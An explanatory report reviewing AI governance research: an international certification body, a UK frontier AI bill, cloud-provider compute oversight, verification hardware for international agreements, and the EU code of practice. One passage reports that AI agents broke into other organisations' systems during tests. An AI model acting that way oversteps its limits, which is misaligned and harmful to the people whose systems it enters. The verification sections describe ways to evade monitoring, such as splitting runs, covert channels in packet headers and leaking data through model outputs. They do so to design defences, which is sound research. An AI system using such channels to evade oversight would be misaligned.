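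The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Instead, participating states would give its certificates force through trade laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. In a stronger version, a country must pass such laws to get its own certificate. States often fail to enforce international agreements because punishing a violator is a burden each would prefer to leave to another. Under the stronger version, a state that did not enforce the rules would risk losing its own certificate. The authors admit that this version would be harder to start and could unravel if a large market left.

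Trager and colleagues took the main features of their proposal from existing bodies in three industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. If a country falls short, the American aviation regulator can ban its airlines from operating in the United States. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states similarly, and ships from a failing state risk being detained or refused at foreign ports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering, puts states with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. It also uses 11 defined outcomes to check whether a country's laws achieve results, and Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to do something similar.

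They cite the record of these bodies as evidence that the approach works. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. The aviation figures are weak evidence of ICAO's effect, because aircraft also improved enormously. The FATF figures show that listing can get governments to change their laws, which is what the IAIO would need to do. But they concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

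### A country that loses its certificate

Suppose an invented country, Tarvia, has a certificate and a growing AI industry. IAIO auditors find that its licensing law looks adequate, but that its regulator has approved several large training runs without evaluation and let a data centre sell computing power to an unlicensed company. Tarvia does not correct these failures, so the IAIO withdraws the certificate.

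Tarvia's developers can no longer sell their models in the participating states. A Tarvian manufacturer of medical scanners loses its customers there too, because its scanners use a Tarvian model to read images. A Tarvian furniture company that designs its chairs with a model from a certified country can keep exporting to them. A carmaker based in a participating state must also replace any Tarvian model in its braking software, or the other participants must keep its cars out.

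Suppose Tarvia exports $4 billion worth of products containing its own AI each year and participating states buy three-quarters of them, so it stands to lose $3 billion in sales. If lax regulation saves its developers $500 million a year, the government has good reason to fix its regulator. But if participating states buy only a tenth of these products, Tarvia risks $400 million and may prefer to stay outside. The threat therefore depends on participating states' share of the world market, and it is weakest at the start, when the scheme most needs members.

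The chip restrictions would take longer to have an effect. Tarvia has ordered 20,000 AI chips from a participating state, which now blocks the sale. Existing export control groups have a "no undercut" rule, which bars members from making a sale that another member has blocked, and the authors suggest copying it. Tarvia's data centres can still use the chips they already have, so they fall behind only as their competitors buy newer ones.

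To regain its certificate, Tarvia could reform its regulator or ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. It could expect the kind of help the Kyrgyz Republic received after a poor ICAO audit in 2016, when experts from four countries went there to train its staff.

The proposal depends on importers being able to tell which AI models went into a product. This is harder than identifying a foreign airline's plane at an airport, because a customs officer inspecting a scanner cannot see which model helped to design it. The authors acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export control systems would have to evolve. They do not explain how an importing state would trace the AI used in a long supply chain. Without a way to do this, the import ban would work only for products sold openly as AI.

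### Other institutions, and what needs international rules

Trager also co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which came out a month earlier and compared four kinds of institution. A commission would help experts agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. A governance organisation would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A "collaborative" would give more countries access to the best models, and a safety project would bring leading researchers together to make AI safer. The IAIO is a detailed design for the governance organisation. It mainly adds certification by country and trade restrictions to enforce it, so it could operate alongside the other three institutions.

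The most discussed design at the time was a different one, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and can refer violations to the UN Security Council. Trager and colleagues thought referral was too slow and political for AI. They also doubted that states with leading AI companies would accept international inspectors, since under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty the agency inspects only the states without nuclear weapons.

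International rules take years to negotiate, so it matters which problems really need them. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examined nine policy areas covering data, compute and models. They looked for four features that give states a reason to act together:

- **Cross-border externalities:** activity in one country harms or benefits people in another.
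- **Regulatory arbitrage:** companies can avoid a rule by moving elsewhere.
- **Uneven governance capacity:** some states lack the skills or money to regulate alone.
- **Interoperability:** national systems work better if they are compatible.

They found a strong case for international rules on companies that provide compute, and the four features clearly apply. A developer can rent computing power abroad, so strict rules in one country achieve little if data centre operators in a neighbouring country don't vet their customers. The resulting model can do harm anywhere. Few governments have the expertise to supervise a large data centre. If reporting rules differ, a developer could split its training between countries so that no regulator sees all of it.

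The case for common rules on privacy is weaker under this test. Companies move data across borders, but a country can protect its own residents fairly well by itself, and governments disagree about how much protection people should have. The IAIO's proposed standards fit this distinction, as they cover compute and public safety and leave privacy to national law. However, the test measures only how much states would gain from common rules, and states may not agree on any even when the gain is large.

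### Whether states would accept it

Trager and colleagues thought in 2023 that leading AI states would probably adopt licensing or something close to it, but the United States has not. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The United States, which has the most important AI companies, would therefore fail its first audit under the standards sketched above. That could change, since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but says divided government makes any law uncertain.

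China could accept outside audits of its regulation and still not get the chips. According to a footnote in the proposal, certification would probably be necessary for receiving chips but not sufficient, because exporting states also restrict them for other reasons. China would keep access to foreign markets for its AI products but lose one of the scheme's two main rewards.

The authors answer that a small group of states could begin and admit others later. They note that 52 governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944. To keep powerful states interested, they suggest reserving board seats for those with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance*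 makes a similar concession about competition between states in general.

A small group would work only if it included the United States. According to the paper, American companies attracted about $47 billion of private AI investment in 2022, compared with $13 billion in China and $4 billion in Britain. A group without the United States would have to ban products containing American AI, which would probably hurt its members' economies more than the American one. A group led by the United States would have the necessary economic power, but China might reasonably see it as American export controls under a new name.

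Trade law is a smaller obstacle. In an appendix, the authors argue that the restrictions are compatible with it on their face. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let states restrict trade to protect life and health or what they consider their essential security interests. Health measures must not discriminate arbitrarily or be disguised protectionism. A restriction may also have to pass a necessity test, in which WTO judges would consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available.

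Preventing a catastrophe would easily qualify as an aim under the WTO's exceptions. Restrictions on products like the scanner are harder to justify, because the scanner may be safe even if its maker used AI from an uncertified country. The importing state would be objecting to how the company made it, and the authors say only that the exceptions "arguably" cover production methods. They expect the WTO's rules to allow the restrictions if they are effective, partly because those rules favour measures based on international standards. Their plan to start small weakens that argument, because a standard written by a few allies would have less claim to be international.

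Deciding who judges compliance is harder. Since the IAIO would audit the regulator and not the company, it would depend heavily on what the regulator chose to show it. A government that wanted to protect its leading developer could approve dangerous models and report no problems. The paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his agency to a company that inspects lifts and said that a notice from the building's owner would be less credible. The paper uses the remark to recommend IAIO monitoring for smaller states, but it applies equally to the United States and China, which would inspect their own companies and whose models would be the most dangerous.

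The proposal includes several partial remedies. The IAIO could keep a register of AI chips, so that it could compare a country's reports with its computing power. States could run their own assessments, as the American aviation regulator does alongside ICAO. Governments could also share sensitive information with a few trusted IAIO staff, as some do with the IAEA. Later research on verification at the Initiative took up the question of how far technology can replace trust here.

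The scheme is therefore more convincing as a way to maintain an agreement than to reach one. The authors partly accept this, since they propose it for when states have "sufficient international consensus" on minimum standards. They wanted a global summit to start the process and governments to agree on the structure within six months. Governments reached no such agreement after the Bletchley summit that November, and the IAIO does not exist. Other researchers have used the work, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a treaty, cites it.

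### A national law with effects abroad

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The Initiative then brought experts together to discuss what the law should contain. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, including Trager, published the resulting report, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, in December 2024.

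The report argues that a British law has to deal with foreign companies, because they develop most frontier models, and that it can influence them without claiming authority over everything they do. One way is a "London Effect", named after the "Brussels effect", in which companies apply EU rules worldwide because that is easier than running a separate version for Europe. Other governments might also copy a well-designed British law, especially since few had regulated frontier AI.

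Caputo and colleagues made several recommendations for the bill and the policy around it:

- Britain should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.
- The law should cover any company, wherever it is based, whose AI might foreseeably do serious harm in Britain.
- The AI Safety Institute should become an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not run from day to day.
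- The government should offer free evaluations and safety certification to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to encourage them to take part.

Under the first recommendation, Britain would decide which foreign regulators to trust, much as the IAIO would decide which countries to certify. The authors wanted an international system of mutual assurances in the long run but recognised that no state could create one alone. They also presented the law as good for growth, because the burden would fall on a few large foreign developers, while British start-ups could build on those companies' models without checking their basic safety.

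The London Effect may be weaker than the Brussels Effect, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a developer that dislikes its rules can release a product there late or not at all. Rules that require testing before release still benefit users everywhere, since a company usually trains one model for every market. A rule about what a chatbot may tell British users would have no such effect, because the company could apply a filter only in Britain.

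The report also left open who would enforce the law. The institute was to remain a scientific body, and it was outside the report's scope to decide whether a new or existing regulator should supervise companies. Ministers would have had to settle this before publishing a bill.

### What happened to the bill

The government never published a frontier AI bill. According to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion article from March 2026, ministers had indicated that a draft would be ready by the end of 2024, and later that a consultation was coming, but neither appeared. In May 2026 ministers announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, which had almost the opposite purpose. IT Brief UK described it as giving departments new powers to revise or repeal regulations they considered outdated.

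Britain continued to rely on voluntary agreements, under which companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let the AI Security Institute test models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that the government might legislate if the agreements stopped giving enough protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The agreements did not guarantee access to models. The Trump administration had for a time blocked foreign testing bodies from seeing new American ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported when the tests resumed in October. A British law might not have prevented this, since a company cannot easily comply with it if the American government forbids it to.

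That summer AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, and pressure for legislation grew. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. It was due for a second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further without government support. The bill was also very different from the Initiative's proposal, which was meant to keep regulation narrow and favourable to innovation.

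The government preferred to amend an existing bill. On 12 October Narayan promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, ITPro reported in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British regulation. One was the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model. A frontier AI bill could have created that power.

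On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He called for developers to be open about risks and for independent experts to check how developers manage them. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* adds that the AI Security Institute will propose international technical standards and that Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Neither article mentions a frontier AI bill.

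Burnham's plan reverses the order that Caputo and colleagues recommended by seeking an international agreement before Britain has its own law to offer as a model. The plan's common standards and independent checks also appear in the Initiative's research, but many other groups had proposed them by then. In the transcript that committee member Liam Byrne published (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), the Prime Minister credits the AI Security Institute, the AI companies and other leaders. The Initiative could have had some indirect influence through the institute, where Claire Dennis now works, but there is no public evidence that it did.

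## Checking compliance through cloud providers and chips

A rule for AI developers works only if somebody can find out what they are doing. Many proposals for checking this start with compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. It is detectable, because a large cluster of chips fills a building and uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can withhold it, whereas anyone can copy a leaked dataset. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and the operations they perform. Finally, very few companies make the most advanced chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share at over 90 per cent as of 2023.

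The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Publications* includes this paper, though most of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, GovAI or Cambridge and only Trager belonged to the Initiative. Its proposals included a global registry of AI chips and built-in limits on how many other chips each one can connect to, according to Health Tech World's *Aim AI policies at hardware to ensure safety, experts say* (2024). It also proposed a "start switch" that several parties would have to operate before a risky training run could begin. The Initiative's own research has concentrated on the more basic problem of how outsiders can learn what a cluster is being used for.

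### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Large clusters are expensive to build, so many AI developers rent computing power from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments enlist these "compute providers" to help enforce AI rules. Trager and Osborne were among the eight authors.

"Governing Through the Cloud" proposes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store basic information about who used how much compute, so that officials could trace a harmful system to its developer. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some of their claims, such as that a training run stayed below a legal threshold. As enforcers, they would refuse to serve a customer who lacked a required licence, or shut down a system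 that was out of control.

Banks already do similar work against money laundering. Under FATF's standards, they verify their customers' identities, keep records and act to stop illicit payments, so governments do not have to watch every account. Cloud companies have some experience of such duties too, because the law can require them to report images of child sexual abuse.

The comparison with banks has limits. An investigator can learn a good deal about a payment from its amount, sender and recipient, but little about the purpose of a computing job from its size. A bank can also usually afford to lose a suspicious customer, whereas a leading AI developer may be one of its cloud provider's largest customers, or part of the same company. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues would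 therefore apply the same duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself. This closes a legal loophole, but Google's cloud staff would have to report on Google's researchers, so a regulator would have to inspect the provider as well.

### What a provider would see of a training run

Suppose a company rents 30,000 chips to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the cluster performs 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> and needs about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days, to finish training.

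The provider would know who was paying, which machines the customer rented and for how long. It would bill for 69 million chip-hours, or nearly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. It could probably also tell that the customer was training a model, because the chips would run almost nonstop for three months and constantly exchange data, whereas the load on chips used to answer users' questions rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers can identify the type of job and the amount of compute from information they mostly already have.

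To know whether the customer had crossed a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the provider would need readings of how heavily the chips had been used, as well as the bill. If each chip has a maximum speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the cluster could perform at most 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 96 days. Real training falls well short of the maximum because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the run would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but at 30 per cent it would reach only 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

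Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not see what data went into the model or whether the customer had tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues hope that customers will eventually be able to prove such facts through confidential computing, which relies on the hardware enclaves that Reuel and colleagues proposed for audits. A government could instead order providers to look inside. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, compares this to the old dispute over encryption backdoors, in which governments wanted companies to build a way into their customers' protected data. Such an order raises constitutional problems in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and the First protects speech. A scheme that uses only bills and technical readings raises much smaller problems, which is a good reason to start with one, though a regulator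 would learn less from it.

To avoid notice, a customer could split the run among three providers. Each would see 10,000 chips and about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, well below the threshold. A regulator could add up the parts only if providers had to report smaller jobs too and the customer used the same name each time. Heim and colleagues list resistance to evasion among the problems that still need research.

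### Compute as a measure of risk

More efficient training could have the same effect as evasion, without any deception. If a developer could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the run would need only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the same cluster would finish it in under ten days. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover a model it was meant to cover. Interconnected's *AI is turning clouds into banks*, a commentator's article, makes this objection to reporting by cloud companies. Legislators can lower the threshold, but the rule would then apply to many more customers, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

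Compute is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A small model trained on data about viruses may be more dangerous than a large one that translates novels. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They would prefer to restrict dangerous AI on the basis of a case for its safety, but they use training compute as a proxy because the science of AI safety is not yet developed enough. When the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative surveyed experts on thresholds in 2025, the participants favoured a mixture of technical and contextual indicators and disagreed about triggers based on compute. Compute thresholds are a poor way to find dangerous small models, but they are easier to defend if crossing one leads only to closer examination, since a harmless developer flagged by mistake then only has to do some paperwork.

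### American rules and a call for international reporting

The United States had begun to give providers some of these duties before *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Developers had to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Heim and colleagues used the order as a case study and recommended extending the providers' duties to cover American customers using frontier-scale compute.

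President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting requirements. Customer identification had another legal basis, an order Trump had signed in January 2021. However, the Commerce Department did not propose detailed rules until January 2024 and had not finalized them when Biden left office.

The idea has outlasted the order. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* calls the lack of oversight of cloud computing a "glaring gap" and notes that both administrations have proposed customer identification. For example, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon. This became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. American interest in the subject now comes more from competition with China than from concern about AI safety. A rule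 motivated by that competition would cover foreign customers but not the American companies that train most of the leading models.

Any national scheme is also weak because customers can go abroad. Heim and colleagues wrote that theirs would succeed only if many countries adopted it. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Trager called for an international reporting regime that would cover both AI developers and compute providers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mentioned the speech in its review of the year but did not claim that any government had adopted the proposal. The speech is evidence of access to officials, but there is no sign so far that it changed any rules.

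### Verifying agreements between states

Reports from cloud companies might satisfy a government that can inspect and fine them, but they would not satisfy a rival government, which might suspect the companies and their own state of hiding something together. Verification is meant to remove this kind of doubt, which the American vice-president, JD Vance, expressed in May 2025. When an interviewer asked him about pausing the development of dangerous AI, he replied that he did not know, because China might not pause, according to a transcript quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

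*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines which agreements states could verify and how. Ben Harack, a doctoral researcher who had spent a decade as a software engineer, led the group of 27 authors. The paper calls the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier.

They deliberately chose assumptions that make compliance harder to check. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms would rapidly increase what a given amount of compute could do. They also assumed that armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too. A method that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The table summarises their findings for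 five kinds of agreement, with regulation divided into two cases.

| Agreement | Example | Main way of checking | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share findings about AI risks | Confirm that the information is authentic and that the recipient safeguards it | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Supply AI chips | Have the recipient show how it uses them | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
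| Pool resources | Work towards a shared international goal | Give members information through a joint institution | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to dangerous computations | Monitor computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Apply common rules to training and use | Record computations and test them in a neutral data centre | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Restrict what AI-enabled weapons may do | Use similar methods, which states may refuse on secret devices | Very limited | Limited |

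Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements today. That is true of the agreements in the first three rows, which resemble older agreements on nuclear energy or shared institutions. But most of the agreements that would limit dangerous AI are in the last three rows, and states cannot yet verify the agreements there well. Rules on computations are especially hard to check because an inspector can learn almost nothing about what a computer is doing by standing beside it.

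The report considers four sources of evidence. States can watch each other without needing permission, using satellites, intelligence and data on electricity supply. This helps to find undeclared sites but reveals little about the work inside them. Interviews with staff and visits by inspectors could begin fairly soon, but people can lie or leak secrets. The other two sources would be hardware on the AI chips and hardware elsewhere in the data centre.

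According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), new mechanisms on chips could support reports on a computing job, such as how much compute it used, that outsiders can verify without seeing private data. But companies such as Nvidia and Huawei would probably have to help build these mechanisms, and it would take several years for the new chips to make up much of the world's supply. A state might also fear that a rival had hidden something else in the chips. Devices outside the chips, for example in the network, can be simpler and use older manufacturing methods. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install these devices in as little as several months.

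### How a state could prove compliance without revealing its data

Suppose two states agree not to train models on certain dangerous biological data. As the Prover trains a model, hardware in its data centre calculates a hash of the data and code, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The Verifier receives only the hashes.

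Later, the Prover brings the data and code to a neutral data centre that both states built and guard. Computers there recalculate the hashes. If these match the ones the Verifier already has, the Prover has supplied the same data it used in training. The computers then search the data for the forbidden material and release only the result. The Verifier's search program must also stay secret, because it may contain knowledge about biological weapons and because a Prover that knew the tests in advance could disguise its data to pass them.

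All this depends on accurate hashes from the Prover's data centre. The Prover could submit hashes of a harmless dataset and train on another. One solution is to use the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. The other is to install separate devices that record everything passing through the network.

Confidential computing is closer to use. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could inspect the code and then run it on the others' private data without seeing the data. He believes the method could already work at scale for commercial models, but he does not trust it with state secrets because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

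Much of the work needed for an arms control agreement remains. Harack and colleagues call for research on attacks against confidential computing, on hardware that can make commitments about network traffic, and on how to design a neutral data centre that neither side could penetrate. They also ask whether inspectors could check and seal a data centre in a shipping container, which an army could then move to a secret location. This might keep the location of military computing secret, but it would not solve the problem of inspecting weapons, because a state is unlikely to let a rival examine the software of a drone it may soon use against that rival. Harack and colleagues estimate that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, but this assumes that governments want verification enough to pay for it.

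The report attracted attention among specialists. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, mentioned it approvingly on social media, and Harack gave the keynote at a New York conference on verification. The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board has published a brief on verification, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. The annual report that the Initiative wrote with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, also covered the subject. Neither publication commits a government to building anything. Several other groups were working on the problem by then, so the UN's interest may not have come from Oxford.

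### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

The Initiative has since set up a lab to turn these ideas into hardware. According to the Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, Trager directs the lab with Amro Awad, and Harack leads its research. The lab expected to publish its first hardware design profile in late 2026. Its affiliates have already written two papers on problems that the verification report left open.

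Cankaya and colleagues examine the network device in their fingerprinting paper, presented at ICML in 2026. They build on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), which divided verification into separate tasks. A Verifier has to know that the Prover described its declared work accurately and that this work followed the rules. It also has to rule out undeclared work on known chips and the existence of undeclared chips. A weakness in any of these tasks limits the whole scheme. The fingerprinting device mainly helps with ruling out undeclared work on known chips, and it also supplies evidence for checking whether the Prover's declarations are accurate.

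The device is a gateway through which all of the data centre's outside traffic must pass. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the contents. The Verifier can later pick hashes at random and demand the matching data, which a separate secure facility checks by repeating the computation. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

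Hashing alone would not stop a Prover from smuggling out the results of secret work. Each network packet has a header with technical details, and some of its fields can take almost any value. A Prover could hide messages in those fields or in the timing of the packets. The gateway therefore overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

The new values have to be unpredictable, or attackers could hijack connections. But if one party chose them alone, it could use them to send messages. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a digital coin flip. The Prover and the Verifier each choose random numbers and commit to them before seeing the other's. The gateway then combines the two sets, so neither side can control the result.

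The two sides also do not have to trust the same processor. A passive optical splitter, a simple component that divides the light in a fibre, gives each side a copy of the signals it needs to check. The Prover can confirm that the Verifier receives only hashes, and the Verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. This is the paper's main advance, because the two sides can trust a component that has no software instead of a complicated chip.

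The largest remaining leak comes from the model's own answers. Repeating a computation does not always produce the same text, because small rounding differences can change which word the model chooses. A Verifier that tolerates these differences leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, the small unit of text that a model produces. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could together leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. A Prover that faked hardware failures could leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

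The 40 million figure is a worst case in which the Prover controls every answer and uses the whole cluster to produce them. Still, a device meant to stop the export of secret results would fail if it let a stolen or forbidden model leave within a week. Making computations exactly repeatable would fix this. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does so, apparently with little loss of speed, so the fix may be practical for large commercial models.

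The gateway also helps with training spread over several sites, because a gateway at each site would record the updates passing between them. But Cankaya and colleagues designed and costed their version for chatbot traffic, and training could send far more data between sites. They have not yet tested a complete device. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while the links they have in mind carry 100 billion. Other researchers, though, have built similar traffic filters that run at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Specialists would then need to test it by trying to defeat it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) had already listed such tests as missing from the field.

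Secret work could continue inside the data centre even with a perfect gateway, which would only make the results hard to get out. But some results are very small. A cluster could run for a month on a military question whose answer was a single yes or no. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend further monitoring inside the cluster and guards who make sure that no hidden radio or cable bypasses the gateway.

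### Untrusted and undeclared chips

Verification that relies on AI chips needs some assurance that nobody tampered with them during production. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined how an attacker could tamper with a chip at each stage from design to manufacture. The attacker could hide a malicious circuit in a component the designer bought from another company, alter the chemical treatment of the silicon, or substitute a different piece of silicon during packaging. A software update cannot repair such changes. Inspecting the whole structure of a finished advanced chip destroys it, so inspectors can examine a sample this way but not the chips that go into use.

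Ilhan and colleagues found that no single safeguard is enough, and they recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most damage if someone had altered them. Independent bodies could carry out the checks using methods that protect the manufacturer's secrets. This is sensible, but it needs cooperation from an industry that guards its designs and production methods closely, and the companies would have to let the checkers in before production began. A gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose could work with chips already in place, so it looks quicker. Trustworthy manufacturing would matter more for confidential computing, where the evidence about a computation comes from the chip itself.

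Neither paper covers chips that a state never declares. CSIS reports that Nvidia's chips have reached China through grey markets, and that Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. That is over 60 times the number in the training run above, although the chips may not be equally powerful. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Chip Security Act that would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms, possibly including regular location checks. Such checks could help with new exports but not with chips that smugglers have already moved or that China makes itself.

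To find hidden clusters, a Verifier would have to rely largely on intelligence and on physical signs of a data centre. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need 42 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and would be hard to hide at one site. Ten sites of about four megawatts each would be much less conspicuous. More efficient training makes detection harder, because a smaller cluster can still produce a dangerous model. Powerful gaming chips are another possible source of compute, and Harack and colleagues think an agreement might have to regulate them too or limit their use for AI.

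## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union began to regulate the developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) before most of the tools for checking on them existed. Its AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a GPAI model in Europe, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The Act states these duties in broad terms. Interface, a European think tank, points out that detailed rules on a fast-moving technology may be obsolete before they take effect, but vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. The Initiative's staff have been closer to this official text than to any other, because one of them helped to lead the drafting.

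### What the code asks of companies

Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, help providers of GPAI models meet Article 53 of the Act. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, a provider must give regulators technical documentation and tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. It must also summarise its training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law.

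The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. They must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The chapter contains ten commitments, according to ISMS.online, a compliance software vendor.

A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way to show that it meets them.

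By August 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories. The Initiative hopes the code will become an international standard, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may shape what other governments expect of frontier developers.

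### Who wrote it

The Act gave the job of organising the code to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models. Independent experts led the writing as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, as Hill reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

The chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts for comment before the final version. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they admitted that they had little time after receiving comments on the first draft and had concentrated on clarifying the text and adding detail. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 11 March, and participants had until 30 March to respond.

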